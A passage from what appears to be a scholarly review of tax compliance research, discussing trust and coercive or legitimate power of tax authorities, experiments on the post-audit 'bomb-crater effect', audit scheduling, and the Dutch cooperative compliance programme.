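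Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the authorities in Varosia. The authorities were described as either trusted, open and helpful or the reverse, and as either effective and well funded, with heavy fines, or the reverse. Students then used nine-point scales to rate their agreement with statements about paying tax. The table gives the average change in points.

| Change in the description | Intended compliance | Voluntary compliance | Enforced compliance |
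|---|---|---|---|
| From low to high trust, when power is low | +1.43 | +0.85 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| From low to high trust, when power is high | +1.06 | +1.33 | −0.15 |
| From low to high power, when trust is low | +1.64 | −0.26 | +2.63 |
| From low to high power, when trust is high | +1.28 | +0.22 | +2.41 |

The main predictions held up well across 44 very different countries. Trust increased intended compliance in all of them. Power increased it in every country except Pakistan, with effects ranging from 0.70 points in India to 3.08 in Japan.

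Trust and power together raised intended compliance by less than the sum of their separate effects. Batrancea and colleagues had predicted instead that power would work better where trust was high. Their result is closer to the 2008 diagram, in which each matters less when the other is high. The scale could also explain the result, because the average for men was already about 7.6 out of 9 when trust and power were both high, which left limited room for a further increase.

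The evidence that power damages voluntary compliance is weaker. Under low trust, power lowered it by a quarter of a point on average, and the effect was statistically significant in only 13 countries. Describing the authorities as powerful made students trust them slightly more, by 0.25 points when the rest of the description was unfavourable and by about 1 point when it was favourable. But the students only read about an effective office with large fines and did not experience a hostile audit.

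In *Drivers of tax compliance* (2025), Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues tested the framework in an antagonistic climate by surveying 1,761 owners of very small Greek firms. Trust had a standardized coefficient of 0.75 for voluntary compliance, almost twice the Austrian figure, and coercive power had a coefficient of 0.32 for enforced compliance.

The Greek study's trust scale averaged answers to three questions, which may explain some of the difference, because such an average contains less random noise than answers to the single Austrian question. An owner who is angry with the state will probably deny both that the tax authority is trustworthy and that he pays "to support the state and other citizens", so the correlation may also partly reflect a general feeling about the state. Only 4.1 percent of the 42,915 owners invited gave complete answers, and these owners may have had unusually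 strong opinions.

### What people say and what they pay

Neither the surveys nor the Varosia experiments recorded anyone's tax payments. This is a serious gap, because people may want to look honest even in an anonymous questionnaire. Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2016), in *Taxperiments*, acknowledge that self-reports and hypothetical scenarios without money at stake are prone to socially desirable answers. They add that researchers can rarely obtain official tax records, and that these often cover groups of taxpayers rather than individuals.

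Some of the questions make the problem worse. Students who had just read that Varosia imposed heavy fines rated how much they agreed that they would pay "because the punishments for tax evasion are very severe". Agreement may show only that they had understood the description. The largest effects in the table come from questions like this one.

In the 44-nation study, Batrancea and colleagues asked students how likely they were to pay tax honestly, and also how they would respond to specific temptations, such as a customer who pays cash and wants no invoice. The two measures should be near opposites, but their correlation was only −0.38, so one accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the other. Students' general statements about paying honestly may predict their behavior in real situations even less well than their answers to hypothetical ones.

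Kirchler and colleagues reviewed a 1987 study in which Russell Weigel, Dick Hessing and Henk Elffers compared questionnaire answers with official records, for people whom the authorities had fined for evasion and people with honest records. Attitudes partly explained how much evasion people admitted to, but did not significantly predict who had actually evaded. Trust in the authority differs somewhat from an attitude to evasion, but the study still gives good reason to doubt any result based on questionnaires alone.

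The behavioural evidence for power is stronger, though it varies by taxpayer. The Danish experiment, which used real returns and random assignment, found that people declared more when they thought detection was more likely. In an American field experiment by Joel Slemrod and colleagues, also covered in Kirchler and colleagues' review, a letter promising "close examination" of the next return increased compliance among low- and middle-income taxpayers but reduced it among high-income taxpayers. Under the framework, resentment could explain the fall, but wealthy taxpayers who expect an audit may instead report less because they treat the return as a first offer in a negotiation.

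The best behavioural evidence on trust in that review comes from Switzerland, where compliance was higher in cantons whose citizens could vote directly on the budget. This fits the idea that people pay more willingly when they have a say in how the government spends the money. But cantons did not get these voting rights at random, and those with cooperative citizens may be more likely to adopt them.

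The Danish results are also evidence against relying on trust alone. Surveys usually place Denmark among the countries where people trust their institutions most, yet taxpayers there still evaded tax on more than a third of the income that only they could report. The results are consistent with the slippery-slope framework, because third-party reporting is a form of power as Kirchler and colleagues define it. It may also be the form least likely to damage trust, since an employer who reports everyone's wages doesn't single anyone out for suspicion. A tax authority that can extend third-party reporting to more kinds of income should probably do so before it increases audits.

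Detection does little to deter evasion, however, if the authority can't collect. Dimitras and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2020 the Greek tax authority carried out more than half a million audits and assessed €10.45 billion in tax and penalties, of which it collected less than 10 percent. If the plumber expected to pay only a tenth of the 60 percent charge, hiding a dollar would cost him 6 cents instead of 30, even if he were sure the auditors would find it.

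Third-party reporting can't easily cover a plumber's cash jobs, because the customers have no reason to report them. Trust can therefore contribute most there, and a tax office could test how much. It could randomly assign self-employed people to receive a helpful phone call, a warning about audits or no contact, then compare what the three groups declare. It would also have to survey them before and after about how much they trust the office and how closely they feel watched. Otherwise, if the people who got the helpful call declared more, the office couldn't tell whether they trusted it more or had just realised that it knew who they were.

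## Coercive power and legitimate power

In the slippery-slope framework, power can either damage trust or build it. Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler (2015), in *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, found that studies disagreed about which happens. They suspected that researchers had been using the same words for different things, so they extended the framework by dividing power and trust into two kinds each.

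### Two kinds of power, two kinds of trust

Coercive power is power that taxpayers feel as pressure through audits, fines and threats. Gangl and colleagues also count rewards as coercive, because rewards, like penalties, change how much taxpayers gain by obeying. By that definition, a grant from the pyramid of supports is coercive. Legitimate power is power that taxpayers accept as rightful. It comes from the authority's legal position, its expertise, the information it shares and people's identification with its aims. An authority can have either kind of power, both or neither.

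Reason-based trust is a deliberate judgement about whether the tax office is pursuing a goal the taxpayer cares about, whether it is competent and means well, and whether circumstances allow it to do its job. Implicit trust is automatic, so a taxpayer who has it files her return as usual without thinking about the office. Such trust may come from years of smooth dealings, a sense of belonging to the same community, or something as slight as a friendly voice on the telephone.

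Gangl and colleagues predict that coercive power and implicit trust reduce each other. A strict audit makes a taxpayer stop and calculate, and it signals that the tax office doesn't trust her. They expect legitimate power and reason-based trust to increase each other. The effect of coercive power on reason-based trust depends on whether people see the coercion as legitimate. Honest taxpayers have reason to trust the office if it competently fines evaders and to distrust it if its fines seem random. This could explain why earlier studies had conflicting results.

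### Three climates

Gangl and colleagues describe three climates between a tax authority and taxpayers. They replace the single synergistic climate of the original framework with a service climate and a confidence climate, and they split voluntary compliance into two corresponding motives.

| Climate | What prevails | How the two sides see each other | Why people pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
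| Antagonistic | Coercive power | Cops and robbers | Enforced compliance: they fear audits and fines | People evade as soon as the authority weakens |
| Service | Legitimate power and reason-based trust | Service provider and clients | Voluntary cooperation: they return fair and helpful treatment | Elaborate rules and procedures cost a lot to run |
| Confidence | Implicit trust | Members of one community | Committed cooperation: they pay from moral duty or habit | Cheats can exploit it |

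An authority with neither power nor trust may have to start with coercion. To move from an antagonistic climate to a service climate, it keeps its audits and fines but adds legitimate power, for example through clearer procedures and competent telephone advice. Years of good experience can then turn reason-based trust into habit, which produces a confidence climate. This climate is easy to lose because visible coercion makes people question the authority's intentions, but if the authority never punishes anyone, cheats may make the system collapse. Gangl and colleagues think a confidence climate may be as unstable as an antagonistic one, and that the service climate is fairly stable.

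Two experiments summarised by Gangl (2021) in *Trust and Cooperation Between Public Authorities and Citizens*, one with taxpayers and one with students, suggest that the effect of a new authority's power depends on the existing climate. Participants imagined paying tax for several years in an antagonistic or a confidence climate, and then learned that the government had changed. A new authority with high coercive and high legitimate power increased trust after an antagonistic climate, but reduced it after a confidence climate. Only high legitimate power with low coercive power preserved confidence. If real taxpayers react in the same way, a country that copies another's successful audit reform in a different climate could get the opposite result.

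### One audit letter, written twice

Official letters often mix the two kinds of power. The American letter that promised taxpayers "close examination" also gave telephone numbers for help, as Hartl, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Does the Sole Description of a Tax Authority Affect Tax Evasion?* To see the difference, suppose a tax office is auditing a plumber who has claimed unusually high costs for materials. He must send his invoices by 30 June. If he doesn't, the law requires the office to disallow the costs and add a 20 percent penalty to the extra tax. A letter that relies on coercive power might read:

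> We have selected your return for audit. You must submit all invoices for materials by 30 June. If you do not, we will disallow these costs and charge a penalty of 20 percent on the extra tax. Our auditors are strict, and we pursue those who underpay.

A letter that relies more on legitimate power might read:

> We are checking your return because your costs for materials were much higher than those of most plumbers. There may be a good reason for this. Please send us your invoices by 30 June. Ms Huber, who has audited building firms for twelve years, can tell you which records we need. If we do not have the invoices by then, the Tax Act requires us to disallow the costs and add a 20 percent penalty to the extra tax. You may appeal against our decision.

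The plumber has the same deadline, penalty and right of appeal in both cases, although only the second letter mentions the appeal. The second letter also explains why the office chose him, where its authority comes from and who can help. It still has some coercive power because it states the penalty. The office could remove that power only by changing the penalty or hiding it from him, and hiding it would be unfair.

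### Describing a tax office to strangers

In *Enhancing Tax Compliance through Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities*, Hofmann, Gangl and colleagues (2014) asked 261 taxpayers, recruited through acquaintances of university staff, to imagine living in a fictional country. In one experiment, 62 people read about an authority whose coercive power rose or fell after a change of government. In another, 78 read about a similar change in legitimate power. Coercive power accounted for 25 percent of the variation in how honestly people intended to pay their taxes, and legitimate power for 20 percent.

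A third experiment divided 121 taxpayers among four descriptions. The table gives their average answers on six-point scales.

| | Neither power | Coercive only | Legitimate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended compliance | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Reason-based trust | 2.77 | 2.64 | 4.36 | 4.47 |
| Implicit trust | 1.75 | 1.48 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Enforced compliance | 3.30 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 4.16 |
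| Voluntary cooperation | 3.14 | 3.34 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| Antagonistic climate | 4.09 | 4.52 | 2.27 | 2.44 |
| Service climate | 2.57 | 2.49 | 4.78 | 4.56 |

Legitimate power raised intended compliance by 1.2 points, with or without coercive power, and accounted for 17 percent of the variation. It also accounted for 42 percent of the variation in reason-based trust and 19 percent in voluntary cooperation. Coercive power accounted for 18 percent of the variation in enforced compliance, but its effect on intended compliance was about a quarter of a point and not statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

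The consequences of evasion also differed between these descriptions. The coercive authority imposed very high sanctions, while the legitimate one made allowances for small errors. People may therefore have liked the legitimate authority partly because it was more lenient.

Hartl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the consequences of evasion constant. Their students imagined being self-employed and decided in each of 40 rounds how much tax to pay, knowing that one randomly chosen round would determine their real payment. The chance of an audit was always 15 percent and the fine always equalled the evaded tax, so evading a euro of tax gained them 70 cents on average. Only the description of the tax office varied. A coercive office was known for severe punishments, while a lenient one seldom audited strictly. A legitimate office employed experts and acted lawfully, while an illegitimate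 one employed early school leavers and acted unlawfully.

Coercive power and legitimate power each increased tax payments in separate experiments, in which 120 students read only about coercive power and 130 read only about legitimate power. In a larger experiment, 368 students read about combinations of the two. Coercive power raised the share of tax they paid from 66 to 81 percent, and legitimate power raised it from 70 to 77 percent. Among students whose tax office stayed the same throughout, those whose office had both kinds of power paid 89 percent, compared with 73 percent for coercive power alone and 68 percent for legitimate power alone. The larger experiment, which used actual payments, does not support the earlier suggestion that legitimate power matters more.

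The wording of the descriptions had more effect than the size of the fine. In a separate experiment with 108 students, participants paid 82 percent of what they owed when the fine was half the evaded tax and 85 percent when it was four times the evaded tax, a difference that was not significant. But the descriptions may have worked partly as instructions, because they told students that taxpayers felt "very forced to cooperate" with the coercive office and "much obliged to cooperate" with the legitimate one.

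### Predictions that failed

Hofmann, Hartl and colleagues (2017), in *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power*, analysed questionnaires from the same three groups of students who had read the descriptions, so their results are not independent confirmation. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales for the two experiments that varied one kind of power at a time, with low power first and high power second in each pair.

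| | Coercive power | Legitimate power |
|---|---|---|
| Intended honesty | 4.10 → 4.92 | 3.74 → 4.92 |
| Reason-based trust | 3.50 → 3.50 | 2.55 → 4.29 |
| Implicit trust | 2.43 → 1.93 (not significant) | 1.97 → 2.34 (not significant) |
| Enforced compliance | 2.73 → 5.27 | 3.36 → 4.70 |
| Voluntary cooperation | 3.56 → 3.61 (not significant) | 2.84 → 3.90 |
| Antagonistic climate | 2.96 → 3.86 | 4.47 → 2.80 |

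Coercive power raised intended honesty without a clear loss of either kind of trust. The fall in implicit trust was not quite significant here and was smaller still among the 368 students, and Hofmann and colleagues had found no significant fall among taxpayers in 2014. But these experiments were a poor test of the prediction that coercion reduces implicit trust. Implicit trust is supposed to grow over years, and the participants had never dealt with the authorities, which were imaginary. Average implicit trust scores were also already near 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to fall.

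The effect of legitimate power on enforced compliance is a more serious problem for the framework. Students who read about a competent, lawful tax office felt considerably more forced to pay and rated its coercive power a full point higher, although the description contained nothing about punishment. They may have reasoned that experts would catch them. If so, some of the apparent benefit of a professional, helpful tax office comes from ordinary deterrence.

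The climates and motives also failed to explain behaviour as the framework requires. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether each one mediated the effect of power on intended honesty. Among the student taxpayers, only reason-based trust did, and only for legitimate power. In a further experiment, 102 students decided how much to claim from an insurer for a broken television. The descriptions changed how much they trusted the insurer but did not significantly change how much they overclaimed.

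Coercion may not make people calculate. Gangl summarises two experiments that measured how much tax students paid, along with their decision times or brain responses. Students tended to decide faster under a coercive authority, and she takes this, together with the brain responses, to mean that they were reacting automatically. But students in one experiment said that coercion made their decisions more rational, so the evidence is mixed. They also paid less tax under the coercive authority than under the legitimate one, while the other experiment found no difference.

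### Taxpayers with a real tax office

People who have paid tax for years have some implicit trust in the tax authority, which coercion could reduce. Gangl, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of powerful authorities and trustful taxpayers*, surveyed 700 taxpayers in Austria, Finland and Hungary. In Finland and Hungary, people who saw their tax authority as more coercive had less implicit trust in it, as predicted. In Austria, they had slightly more. The researchers suggest that some people may see coercion as protection and others as a threat. This is plausible, but to make it a prediction they would have needed to measure beforehand how people saw coercion.

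The survey also found almost no correlation between coercive power and intended compliance (0.02). Committed cooperation had the highest correlation, at 0.27, and voluntary cooperation had no significant one. Gangl reports a similar pattern in representative samples of Austrian and Dutch entrepreneurs, where committed cooperation was associated with higher compliance, enforced compliance was associated with lower compliance, and voluntary cooperation had no association. If people who pay in return for good service are no more honest than others, the service climate may be less valuable than the framework implies. However, these are correlations between questionnaire answers, and a person may feel forced to pay because they have been caught evading.

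In a field experiment in Austria, tax officials regularly contacted some recently established firms, monitored them and gave them friendly reminders of their obligations, while other firms had no personal contact. According to Gangl, the supervised firms were more likely to pay the tax they owed but less likely to pay it on time. They may have relied on the official to call when a payment was due. Because the same officials both helped and monitored the firms, the experiment can't separate the effects of coercive and legitimate power. It does suggest that an office offering reminders should make clear that the deadline applies whether or not anyone calls.

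Taxpayers may distinguish between the two kinds of power in unexpected ways. Gangl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 self-employed people and 30 tax auditors for *The Relationship Between Austrian Tax Auditors and Self-Employed Taxpayers*. The interviewees described their dealings in terms of power and trust, but also mentioned things the framework had overlooked, such as deadlines as a form of coercion and personal assistance as a source of trust. The plumber might therefore feel some pressure from the date in the second letter, however politely the office explains it.

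### Is legitimate power just trust?

Gangl and colleagues distinguish legitimate power from reason-based trust, although they call them "two sides of the same coin" and critics could object that they are the same attitude. Legitimate power is a perception that the authority has rightful influence, while trust is a decision to make oneself vulnerable to the authority. A plumber might accept that the tax office is lawful and expert, yet refuse to tell it about a doubtful deduction before it asks.

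The questionnaires hardly measure this difference. In the student experiments, one statement about legitimate power was that the tax authority "knows how to give good advice to taxpayers", and one about reason-based trust was "I trust the tax authority in Chomland because it gives me competent advice." Someone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second. The experimental descriptions are also interchangeable. Gangl and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers who described an authority as powerful and trustworthy had really described coercive and legitimate power.

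In the three-country survey, legitimate power and reason-based trust correlated at 0.66, or about 0.77 after a standard correction for random error in the scales. That is high, but not high enough to show that they are identical. The two kinds of trust correlated even more strongly with each other, at 0.73 before correction and about 0.79 after. The survey therefore gives at least as much reason to doubt that the two kinds of trust are distinct as to doubt that trust and legitimate power are. Coercive and legitimate power are much easier to tell apart, with a correlation of only −0.12.

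A better test would measure trust by the risks people take. A tax office could randomly send the two versions of the audit letter to self-employed people, ask them afterwards how lawful and competent they think the office is, and then invite all of them to report mistakes in earlier returns, with the same penalty for everyone who did. If the second letter improved people's opinion of the office but did not lead them to report more mistakes, legitimate power would have increased without trust. If it increased both, legitimate power and trust might still be the same thing.

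## What taxpayers do after an audit

The plumber will file another return the year after his audit. A penalty may have taught him to declare all his income, or he may decide that the tax office won't audit him again for a while and that he can safely hide some cash income.

The bomb-crater effect is a fall in compliance just after an audit. Mittone, in *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion*, named it after soldiers in the First World War, who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a bomb couldn't fall in the same place twice. Laboratory experiments have found the effect many times, but tax records more often show an increase in declared income after an audit.

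### Sixty tax returns in an hour

In a typical experiment, a student at a computer receives an income, decides how much tax to pay, and then finds out whether the computer has selected him for an audit. If the computer audits him and he underpaid, he owes the missing tax and a fine. He then receives another income and files again, usually dozens of times. At the end, the researchers pay him real money according to how he did.

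Mittone ran eight versions of an experiment at the University of Trento, each with 30 students and 60 rounds. Evasion almost always rose in the round after an audit, and sometimes stayed high for two or three rounds. This happened even when a spinning wheel showed students their chance of an audit, when their taxes paid for a scholarship fund, and when the instructions described a gamble and never mentioned tax.

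In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) gave 120 business students an income of 1,000 units in each of 60 rounds. The students owed 200 units in tax each round, and those caught evading had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of three times that amount. In the group with randomly timed audits, students had paid in full in 110 of the audited rounds. After 58 of these rounds (53 percent), the student underpaid in the next round, and after 34 the student paid nothing.

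Payments in these games vary a good deal anyway, so that result may be less dramatic than it looks. When Kasper and Alm compared audited participants with unaudited ones, they found no significant response to audits and no bomb-crater effect. However, in their statistical analysis, Kastlunger and colleagues compared rounds after an audit with other rounds and found that randomly timed audits made full payment less likely in the next round.

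### False beliefs and loss repair

Students may evade more after an audit because they wrongly believe that another won't follow soon, or because they want to win back what the fine cost them. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, call the second motive loss repair. Mittone (2015) separates the two explanations by whom they should affect. The false belief should increase evasion among anyone who has been audited, but loss repair should do so only among people who paid a fine.

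Suppose the plumber can evade 300 euros of tax, but must pay 1,200 in total if an audit catches him. If the chance of an audit is always 0.3, evasion costs him 360 on average, which is more than he gains. But after an audit he thinks the chance has fallen to 0.1. He now expects evasion to cost only 120, so he evades. Since the true chance is still 0.3, he loses 60 on average.

A plumber who wants to repair his loss may know that the chance of an audit is still 0.3. He has just paid 1,200, and an honest return won't bring any of it back. Evading 300 in tax gives him a 0.7 chance of recovering a quarter of it.

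In Kastlunger and colleagues' experiment, students caught evading had to pay four times the tax they had evaded, and the chance of an audit was 0.15. Evading 300 in tax would therefore have cost them 180 on average, so a student who evaded after an audit may have been making a good bet. A false belief that an audit was less likely right after another would explain why he evaded then and not earlier.

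Their results seem to favour false beliefs over a wish to recover fines, because the honest students who evaded after an audit had no fine to win back. Students caught evading cut their payments further after the audit in only 37 percent of cases, while honest students cut theirs in 53 percent. But the comparison is uneven, since a student who had already paid nothing couldn't pay less.

Kastlunger and colleagues still gave loss repair a minor role. In the 59 cases where a fined student cut his payment further, larger fines went with lower payments (a correlation of −0.47). Part of this correlation results from how the cases were selected. A student who had paid 20 of the 200 he owed got a large fine and was counted only if he then paid less than 20, while a student who had paid 180 got a small fine and could be counted after paying 150.

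Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, tested the false-belief explanation by asking students what they believed. In each of 30 rounds, 144 students owed 400 units of tax. The students didn't know that the computer audited 6 people in every group of 24. They had to estimate this number from their own audits and those of five other people, and the best guesser won a prize.

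After an audit, students evaded about 57 units more than they otherwise would have, compared with average evasion of 166 units. Evasion rose by about 52 units even in the quarter of cases where the student's guess was closest to what their information implied, and by 62 in the rest. If false beliefs had caused the increase, it should not have appeared when the guesses were good. Fines had no significant effect in either group once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between students. In the version published in 2017, Mittone and colleagues therefore concluded that neither explanation was satisfactory. They suggest that people may work out the odds calmly and then decide how much to pay based on emotion.

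However, their test didn't measure whether each student expected to be audited himself. They asked only how many of the 24 people the computer would audit, so a student could correctly answer six and still feel sure that he wouldn't be one of them.

In *Tax compliance after an audit*, Kasper and Rablen (2023) asked 273 people to estimate their own chance of being audited and paid them more for accurate estimates. They also varied how the computer chose whom to audit.

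| Whom the computer audited | Change in compliance after an audit | Change in the stated chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Random people, with a known chance of 10 percent | −13.2 points | −4.3 points |
| Random people, with an unknown chance between 5 and 15 percent | −2.8 points (not significant) | −2.2 points |
| The tenth of people who had reported least | +19.2 points | −5.2 points |

The first row is the best evidence for a false belief, because Kasper and Rablen reminded people in every round that the chance of an audit was 10 percent, yet they still thought it had fallen after an audit. People who didn't know the exact chance had some reason to revise their estimate upwards, which partly offset the mistake. In the third version, people who declared more after an audit were right to think another one less likely.

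The rise of 19.2 points probably overstates the effect of the audits. This version selected people for audit in rounds when they had declared unusually little, and many would have declared more in the next round anyway, just as the factories Gray and Scholz studied tended to improve after a bad year.

Kasper and Rablen also point out that someone who has paid in full can't respond to an audit by paying more. When they left out audits of such people, along with rounds that followed a report of zero and no audit, the 13.2-point fall became a rise of 7.3 points. But this correction biases the result upward. Suppose someone ignores audits and tosses a coin in every round to decide whether to pay everything or nothing. Leaving out the audits that found full payment keeps only those that found no payment, after which his payment can't fall, so audits will appear to make him pay more.

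The drop in compliance after an audit keeps appearing in new experiments, including one by Fedeli (2026), who did not measure beliefs and so treats the explanation as open. False beliefs are the better-supported explanation, but they may not account for the whole drop.

### What tax records show

Guala and Mittone (2005), in *Experiments in economics*, argue that many experiments add to a "library of robust phenomena" rather than aim at a particular real-world setting, and that this library has to be applied case by case. One such phenomenon, the bomb-crater effect, mostly does not appear among real taxpayers.

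Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro compared audited Italian taxpayers with similar unaudited ones and found that audits led to a lasting increase in the income people declared. In the earlier Trento experiment, which Santoro also worked on, evasion rose by 57 units.

Tax offices, like factory inspectors, tend to pick likely offenders, so random audits give a fairer test of how audits affect compliance. DeBacker and colleagues studied random audits in the United States, and Advani, Elming and Shaw studied them in the United Kingdom. According to Kasper and Rablen's review, both studies found that people complied more on average after an audit, as the Danish experiment did.

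Audits don't always improve compliance. Kastlunger and colleagues cite an older study of randomly audited American returns, in which audits in 1969 had only a minor effect on how often people broke the rules in 1971 and none on the average amount they evaded. They also cite research on value-added tax in Argentina and Chile, where audits made evaders less compliant. Mittone and colleagues cite a study by DeBacker and others that found a strong bomb-crater effect, a drop in compliance after an audit, among corporations. The effect is named after soldiers who sheltered in craters because they believed a shell wouldn't land in the same place twice, but corporations presumably don't choose their tax strategy that way.

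Whether an audit pays for itself can depend on how long the taxpayer keeps paying more tax afterward. Suppose an audit costs the tax office $2,000 and recovers $1,500. If the taxpayer pays $600 more the next year, and the increase shrinks by a third each year after that, the office eventually collects another $1,800 and makes a profit of $1,300. If the increase disappears after one year, the profit is only $100.

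Audits may also lead people who weren't audited to pay more tax. Kasper and Rablen cite several studies, including one by Boning and colleagues, in which people who observed someone else's audit became more compliant. The Trento students, however, hardly changed their payments when they saw that the computer had audited others.

### Audits that find nothing

The increase in compliance seems to come from audits that uncover extra income. Mazzolini and colleagues found no increase among taxpayers whose audits uncovered none. Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts this for an honest taxpayer, because the audit costs him no money and so doesn't change his next decision.

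Gemmell and Ratto, using British data, and Beer and colleagues, using American data, reported that compliance fell among people whom auditors had found compliant. The British finding looks fragile, because Advani, Elming and Shaw analysed a longer version of the same data with a different method and found no change. The evidence that a clean audit does little to improve compliance is stronger than the evidence that it reduces it.

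An audit can still reduce later compliance, since auditors can miss evasion. If a plumber has $5,000 in unreported cash income and the auditor checks only his invoices for materials, the plumber learns that the tax office can miss cash. Kasper and Rablen note that compliance falls after audits conducted by post, which are probably poor at detecting evasion. An honest plumber may also comply less afterwards, either because he resents the days he spent looking for receipts or because he thinks he is unlikely to be audited again soon.

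These possibilities need different remedies. A more thorough audit would stop an evader from learning that his method works, but it would take up more of an honest person's time. Researchers who group everyone with a clean result together can't tell which problem they are observing.

### Why the laboratory and tax records differ

In the standard experiment, student participants already know the rules, the tax rate, the fine and the chance of another audit, so an audit teaches them nothing. A real audit may be the first time anyone has explained to a plumber which costs he can deduct. In *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, Christiansen (2024) studied random audits of more than 17,000 returns, using auditors' judgements of how willing each self-employed taxpayer was to comply. Christiansen concludes that audits can serve as personal guidance as well as deterrence. Such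 guidance would help most with people who, like Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organizations, mean to comply but make mistakes.

An audit also gives the tax office information about the taxpayer. Advani, Elming and Shaw attribute the British increase to the office's better knowledge of what an audited person is likely to earn in the next few years. If the auditor has just established that the plumber earns about $60,000, a return showing $35,000 will look odd. If they are right, the effect should fade as the information goes out of date, quickly for a plumber whose income varies a lot and slowly for a landlord whose rents hardly change.

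Students in an experiment can also hide all their income, but a real taxpayer trying to win back a fine has little chance of hiding anything that third parties have reported.

The risk of another audit also differs. Experimenters usually keep it constant, so participants who think it has fallen after an audit are mistaken. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that in a less certain setting, an audit may lead people to expect more audits and to report more accurately. They will be right if the tax office returns to people it has caught, as with Harrington's strict group. But if a busy office rarely audits anyone two years in a row, the plumber who relaxes after an audit has judged the risk correctly. That might explain the result for corporations, whose advisers probably know how often auditors come back.

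### When to audit again

Auditing at fixed intervals is a poor choice. Kastlunger and colleagues audited one group of students nine times, every second round up to round 18. The students seem to have noticed the pattern, and they paid about 7,960 units in tax and fines over the whole experiment, compared with an average of 9,620 in the other groups.

Another group had audits in each of the first three rounds and six more by round 20. These students became more likely to pay in full after an audit, perhaps because they had learned that one audit could directly follow another. The comparison makes this schedule look somewhat more effective than it was, because the rounds without an audit include the last 40, when audits had stopped and payments were falling. Average payments dropped from 144 units in rounds 11 to 20 to 71 in the last ten. In a second experiment with a similar schedule, the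 researchers held one audit back until round 31, and payments held up until about round 50.

A taxpayer's first experiences may have a lasting influence, which Morreale, Mittone and Casal call the echo effect in *Social dynamics in tax compliance*. In one of Mittone's early experiments, students who had all their audits in the first 30 rounds paid 28 percent more tax over the full 60 rounds than students who had them all in the last 30. The students audited early kept paying after the audits stopped. Kastlunger and colleagues found a weaker echo that faded, so it would be unwise to count on the effect of one audit lasting a whole career. But a tax office could reasonably check a new business in its first year or two, before the owner concludes that nobody checks.

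When an audit finds errors, the office can make a second audit likely enough to deter evasion and tell the taxpayer about the higher chance. Suppose it audits 1,000 self-employed people a year and finds errors in 400 of the returns. With the fourfold bill from the plumber's example, evasion stops paying once the chance of an audit exceeds 25 percent, provided auditors find everything that is hidden. Rechecking a random 30 percent of the 400 the next year would take 120 audits. The 600 people with clean results stay in the ordinary draw, and if it covers 3 percent of taxpayers, about 18 of them will be audited again. Together, these audits would use less than a seventh of the office's capacity. Someone who misunderstood a single deduction may need only a short check of that deduction.

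The letter that closes a clean audit should tell the taxpayer which items the auditor checked. If she checked only a plumber's materials, for example, the letter shouldn't certify his whole return. It should also tell him that he is as likely as anyone else to be audited next year, if that is true. The tax office could test the effect of this last statement by including it in letters to a random half of the people it clears and comparing what the two halves declare the following year.

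Some tax offices may prefer to reward a clean audit with several years without another. Taxpayers would then be right to believe that they won't be audited again soon, which is the belief behind the "bomb crater effect". The promise carries little risk with a clerk whose employer reports her wages, but a plumber who takes cash could use it to plan his evasion.

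## Running a cooperative compliance programme

Some tax authorities promise large companies fewer audits, but a single clean result is not enough to qualify. In cooperative compliance, a company tells the tax office early about its doubtful tax positions, and the office gives an early opinion on them and audits the company less. The name comes from the OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* (2013), which used it in place of the older "enhanced relationship".

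Suppose a Dutch machinery maker plans to sell its patents to a foreign subsidiary, and its tax director isn't sure what price the tax office will accept. Normally she would file the return and wait for an audit. In Austria, eight to ten years could pass between a transaction and the final legal decision (Elmecker, Fahrenberger and colleagues, 2016, *Horizontal Monitoring Evaluationsbericht*). In a cooperative programme, she asks the tax office before the sale. If the office thinks the price is €20 million too low, the company can raise it, drop the sale, or go ahead and argue in court.

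### What each side promises

The Dutch programme, called horizontal monitoring, is the best documented. Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues (2012), in *Tax supervision*, describe how a large company joins:

1. The tax office updates its profile of the company, and the two sides meet to discuss what they expect of each other.
2. They assess whether the company is willing to be open and able to control its tax affairs.
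3. They settle as many old disputes as they can.
4. They sign an agreement.
5. The company examines and improves its tax control framework, which is its internal system for finding and reporting tax risks.
6. The office adjusts its audits to how well the framework works.

The machinery maker's framework might include a rule that nobody signs a large foreign contract until the tax department has read it. Internal auditors would check a sample of contracts, and an external auditor would check their work. The tax office examines these controls and tries not to repeat checks that others have done well. As in enforced self-regulation, the tax office relies on the company's own inspectors, but here the state still writes the rules.

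An external auditor's approval may not be enough, though. The OECD's *Co-operative Tax Compliance* (2016) points out that an amount too small to matter in a multinational's accounts can still matter for tax in one country. An auditor might reasonably ignore a €5 million error in a group that earns €2 billion, but the Dutch tax office shouldn't.

Under the model agreement, the company must submit any position that the office might dispute and answer the office's questions quickly and completely. The office must give its opinion as soon as possible, but the agreement sets no deadline, and a tax director who waits a year for an answer has gained little certainty.

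A company and the tax authority can disagree about the law without ending their compliance agreement. In 2010, after members of parliament asked about VAT avoidance by two banks, the Dutch finance minister said that such an agreement loses its basis when a company uses aggressive tax structures without being fully open about them.

Removal from the programme is a fairly weak threat on its own. Suppose a hidden scheme would save the machinery maker €10 million, and the penalty if the office finds it is another €10 million on top of the tax. A company that cares only about money will use the scheme unless the chance of detection is at least 50 percent. If membership is worth €1 million a year, losing it from next year on costs €4 million at Scholz's discount factor of 0.8. This lowers the chance of detection needed to deter the company only to about 42 percent, so the office still has to look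 for schemes that companies don't disclose.

### The Dutch expansion and the Stevens review

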